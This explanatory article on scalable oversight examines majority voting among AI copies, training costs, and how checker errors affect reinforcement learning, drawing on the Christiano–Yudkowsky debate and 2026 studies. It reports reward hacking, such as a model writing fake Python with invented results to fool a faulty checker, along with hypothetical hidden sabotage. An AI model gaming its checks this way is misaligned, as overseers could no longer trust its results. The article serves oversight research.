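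The vote among three copies gives some idea of R. If a lone bad copy's proposal wins with probability q, the vote divides a small failure rate by about 1/(3q). If a capability step relies on three answers and any bad one spoils the result, R′ is about 3. The condition then limits what the vote may cost:

| Chance q that a lone bad copy wins | Errors divided by (R) | Highest acceptable cost, in capability steps |
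|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

A vote that costs as much capability as one step adds is just worthwhile at q = 0.1, but not at q = 0.2.

Christiano proposed no scale for measuring capability, so Δ and Δ′ remain unknown. He thought the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from a related calculation. It models oversight in several levels and works out how many levels give the best chance of success. In its numerical examples, that chance is below 52% when the system under oversight is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and lower still for stronger systems. (Elo is a rating scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%.)

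### The starting threshold

R need not be constant. If good copies always recognise a bad proposal, a vote among three reduces a failure rate of ε to about 3ε², so R is about 1/(3ε). That is about 33 if ε is 1%, and about 333,000 if ε is one in a million. For the same loss of capability, the vote therefore reduces the failure rate by a much larger factor when the system is already reliable.

Christiano concludes that in this case the plan is almost guaranteed to work if ε starts low enough. Some number N of capability steps will more than make up for the capability that one vote costs, and N doesn't depend on ε. A vote followed by N capability steps turns ε into 3ε²R′^N, which is an improvement if

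ε < 1/(3R′^N).

When R′ is 100 and each vote takes 1.2 units, N is 2 and the threshold is one in 30,000. When each vote takes 2 units, which was too much with R fixed at 1,000, N is 3 and the threshold is one in 3 million. The table shows two systems with N = 2, one above the threshold and one below it.

| Cycles completed | Failure rate, starting below the threshold | Failure rate, starting above it |
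|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 3,300 |
| 2 | 1 in 37 billion | 1 in 370 |
| 3 | 1 in 46 quadrillion | 1 in 5 |

An overseer who fails once in 10,000 consultations would be very reliable by human standards, but the procedure that makes the first system perfectly reliable makes the second unreliable.

At best, a vote squares the failure rate ε. Christiano expected that good copies would usually miss some bad proposals, so that a vote would instead divide the failure rate by a roughly constant factor, which he hoped would be large. He also noted that the reliability of the human and of the training method limits how low ε can go.

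Errors that all copies share also limit R. If a fraction s of failures affects every copy, a vote leaves a failure rate of at least sε, so R can't exceed 1/s. When one failure in a hundred is shared, R is at most 100 however small ε becomes. In the example with R′ = 100, a vote would then have to use up less than one unit, so even 1.2 would be too much. Later votes may achieve less still, because the failures that survive the first vote are mostly shared ones.

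### How training keeps the cost down

Without training, voting with fresh subanswers multiplies the number of consultations at every level. With three votes per question, a tree with ten subquestions per question and six levels below the top takes 2.3 billion consultations.

Distillation keeps the number of calls from multiplying with each round. In each round, three copies answer a training question, and each makes ten calls to the current model for help, for a total of 33 calls. The new model then learns to give the group's chosen answer in a single call. The next round also needs only 33 calls per training question, because each subanswer takes one call no matter how many votes went into the model's training examples.

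Seven rounds reach the same depth as the tree. The first round takes 3 calls per training question, because no model is available yet, and the other six take 33 each, for a total of 201. With a million training questions per round, that is about 200 million calls, less than a tenth of what the tree uses for one question. The finished model can then answer each new question with one call.

In the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, producing a training example took between 3 and 10 calls each to the model and to the imitator that splits questions. The model trained on each example about ten times, so producing examples took roughly as much computation as learning from them, and the whole method took about twice as much as ordinary training. Three votes per example would triple the computation for producing examples and so double the total.

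Whether anybody adopts the method may depend on keeping votes out of everyday use. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a safe but very slow system could stay ahead of other AI projects. He would accept a slowdown of perhaps 20 to 1, but Christiano thinks a plan with even a tenfold slowdown is almost certain to fail. Taking ten votes on each training example avoids the tenfold slowdown in use that would come from taking ten votes on every question.

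### Errors that training adds

The trained models in the 2018 experiments were always slightly less accurate than the groups they imitated. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a gap could widen in real use, because someone has to choose training questions that cover both the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up along the way.

Every copy of the new model has the same flaws from training. A vote in the next round can correct an error that one copy makes by chance, but if the model never learned to handle some kind of log file, all three copies will probably misread such files.

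Suppose the votes remove every chance failure, but each round of training adds errors on a fraction d of questions, and all copies share them. If each round relies on three answers from the last model, and any bad answer spoils the result, ten rounds bring the failure rate to about

d × (3^10 − 1)/2 = 29,524d.

To keep this below 1%, d has to be below about one in 3 million. Without voting, an overseer would have to meet the same standard, so voting only shifts the requirement from the overseer to the training. Training several models separately and having them vote would make some of these errors private to one model, but it would multiply the cost of training, and different models still share many mistakes.

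Training can also remove errors. If 1% of the examples contain random mistakes, a model that learns the most common answer to each kind of question will not reproduce them. So training may already remove the errors that voting is meant to remove.

### Rewards that average out failures

Christiano thought reliability amplification was necessary when a model learns by imitation, but that this might be different for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions that earn a high reward.

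Suppose the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and fails 1% of the time. Its failures can change an action's average score by at most 0.01. If a good action should score 0.9 and sabotage 0.1, even malicious failures only move the averages to about 0.89 and 0.11. A model trained on these scores still learns to choose the good action, but a model that imitated the overseer would copy its failures.

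Christiano also saw a limit to this argument. Training never finds exactly the best behaviour, so some chance of a bad decision may always remain, and capability steps will multiply it. A model that commits sabotage once in a million actions loses only about a millionth of its average reward, so training only weakly discourages the sabotage.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how random scoring errors affect a common training method for language models. The model gives several answers to a question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Let J be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In their simplified model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

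−ηJp²(1−p)²/σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything except J is positive, so the model improves if J is above zero and gets worse if J is below it. If the checker makes both kinds of mistake with probability ε, J is 1 − 2ε. The dividing line is then one half, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, which makes sense because training on many noisy marks amounts to a very large vote.

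Rad and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs. They conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not the performance it eventually reaches. Speed still matters when the goal is a very low failure rate. Late in training, the share of wrong answers is inversely proportional to the square of the training time if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only to the training time itself if it sometimes does. Going from 1% wrong answers to one in a million takes about 100 times as long in the first case and 10,000 times as long in the second.

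Explicit votes could therefore save computation even where averaging would eventually succeed. According to the formula for late training, using the majority vote of three checkers that each err 1% of the time, instead of a single such checker, cuts the number of steps needed to reach a given low failure rate to about a sixth.

### Random and lasting errors in training

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) supports the averaging argument for errors that come and go at random. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and reversed all the test results for a group of answers with a fixed probability. Training without errors raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered this score by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, but the score dropped substantially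 at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

Reversing a group's marks makes the model learn the exact opposite from that group. If this happens with probability u, then on average 1 − 2u of the training signal remains, or 60% when u = 20%.

The errors in this experiment changed each time a problem came up, so no problem was consistently mismarked. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the test results, the errors were no longer random. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 for error-free marks. Each judge's score comes from a single run, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made.

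*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies answer keys that stay wrong. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn maths almost as well from answers that were all wrong as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing these, they found that training on the rest gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on right answers, and no higher than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

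They then studied mistakes that people had really made. They corrected 62% of a sample of 600 database questions from a widely used collection. Models trained on the original version were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. An answer key with a mistake is like an overseer that always gets the same question wrong, and averaging its answers to that question won't reveal the mistake.

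A model can also learn to look for the overseer's failures. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic with checkers that had deliberate faults. Faults that made checkers reject right answers only delayed learning. One checker rejected everything written in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

Faults that accepted wrong answers did more damage. One checker accepted any number close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, and learning stalled. Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

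These results undermine the claim that a 1% failure rate changes the reward by only 0.01. The claim depends on the rate staying at 1% whatever the model does, but training makes the model produce more of whatever the overseer wrongly approves. The failure rate at the start also doesn't predict the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept near misses on only one side of the right number, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the model ended up worse.

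Three copies of a faulty checker would all accept the word "python", so voting wouldn't help. Using a correct checker for one step in ten mostly restored learning where it had stalled, though the collapsing model needed a correct checker on every second step. For faults of this kind, an occasional judgement from a much better overseer probably helps more than many extra votes.

### The Farlamp project

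None of these experiments repeated rounds of amplification. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, had set out to do so in 2019. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes the plan to take the code from Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments, adapt it to reinforcement learning, and deliberately make the overseer fail. Möhn wanted to learn when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and therefore whether the method always needs explicit reliability steps.

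Möhn's first report covered a tiny model on easy tasks. One encouraging result was that the trained model, unlike those in the 2018 experiments, became more reliable than the group supervising it. The most likely explanation is that the small model couldn't learn any pattern in the deliberate failures, so it learned the right answers instead.

The experiment couldn't show whether this would continue with larger models, harder tasks or failures that follow a pattern. It also used ordinary supervised learning, so it didn't test the argument about rewards. According to Möhn, the other results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes.

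The project ended before the reinforcement learning experiments. Möhn (2020) explains in *I'm leaving AI alignment* that Christiano had paid for nine months of work and that two funds then rejected applications for more funding. Möhn thought the results hadn't been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue.

### Imperfect copies

Yudkowsky's critique includes two objections that would matter even if voting worked perfectly. One is that the copies won't be good enough. He argues that imitating somebody exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a particular master than one whose style scholars can't tell from that master's. A model able to imitate people exactly would therefore be very powerful, and possibly dangerous, before anyone could use it for this plan.

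Whether an inexact copy is safe depends on what it gets wrong. A copy that is only slightly less intelligent than the original is probably harmless, but one that merely passes for the original in conversation could differ in any way that a human judge fails to notice. Later rounds add to the difficulty because the new model imitates a group of imitations, and Yudkowsky wants evidence that good character survives that too.

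In the comments on evhub's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), one commenter summarized Yudkowsky's view that errors in copying a person are a bigger risk than the person's untrustworthiness, even if those errors are random. On this view, anyone who could make copying errors as rare as the person's own failures would already have built a human-level AI, and somebody else would have built one years earlier by an easier route. Yudkowsky replied that this was close, and added that schemes like HCH would fail well before the point where even a faithful copy breaks down. If a person fails once in a million consultations and copying adds a failure in every 10,000, copying causes 99% of the failures, so finding a more reliable person hardly helps.

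Yudkowsky recalls that Christiano had earlier considered using redundancy to guard against bad copies too. Developers would train a million varied models to predict what a person does, so that at least one would predict faithfully. Wherever the predictions differed enough, the developers would ask the real person and discard the models that had been wrong. Yudkowsky objected that this would be a million times slower. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown was unacceptable, and had become pessimistic even about versions with less overhead.

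Christiano also agrees that nobody can count on perfect imitation. His plan allows copies to make many mistakes, as long as the mistakes only make them less competent and don't set them against their users. To ensure this, he relies on two further methods, having a more capable overseer inspect how a model arrived at its action, and searching for situations in which a model would behave especially badly or for proof that there are none. He says he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either method turned out to be impossible.

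Learning from rewards doesn't remove the need for such methods. An overseer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals, and no test of its solutions would reveal that.

### Sound parts and unsound wholes

The other objection is that a group can be untrustworthy even if all its members are trustworthy. Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order a favourite dish. In the same way, good people who carry out small steps of a computation can't steer it toward good ends if none of them understands what it does.

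Yudkowsky's test case is a group of people who each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and learning algebra by the evening. He doubts that they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks, except by blindly running a program that understands more than they do. In that case, they couldn't tell whether the program was using the technique for good or ill.

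A system that votes can still fail when all its parts are good. Its chance of failure is at most the chance that some part is bad plus the chance that a system made entirely of good parts fails. Voting reduces only the first of these. If the second is 1%, even perfectly reliable copies can't guarantee a failure rate below 1%.

Christiano replies that he never assumed that a system made of good parts must be good. He thinks a system turns against its users because of particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever earns the most approval. He wants to begin with weak agents without such pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He accepts that well-meaning agents could still set up a dangerous search, and that the plan would then face the original problem again.

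Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether difficult thinking can be broken into pieces that the people doing it understand. Christiano hoped to settle this by finding and trying simple tasks on which they expected different results. Anyone running such a trial would have to judge the whole group's answers, since checking each member's work might turn up no mistakes even if the group's answer was wrong.
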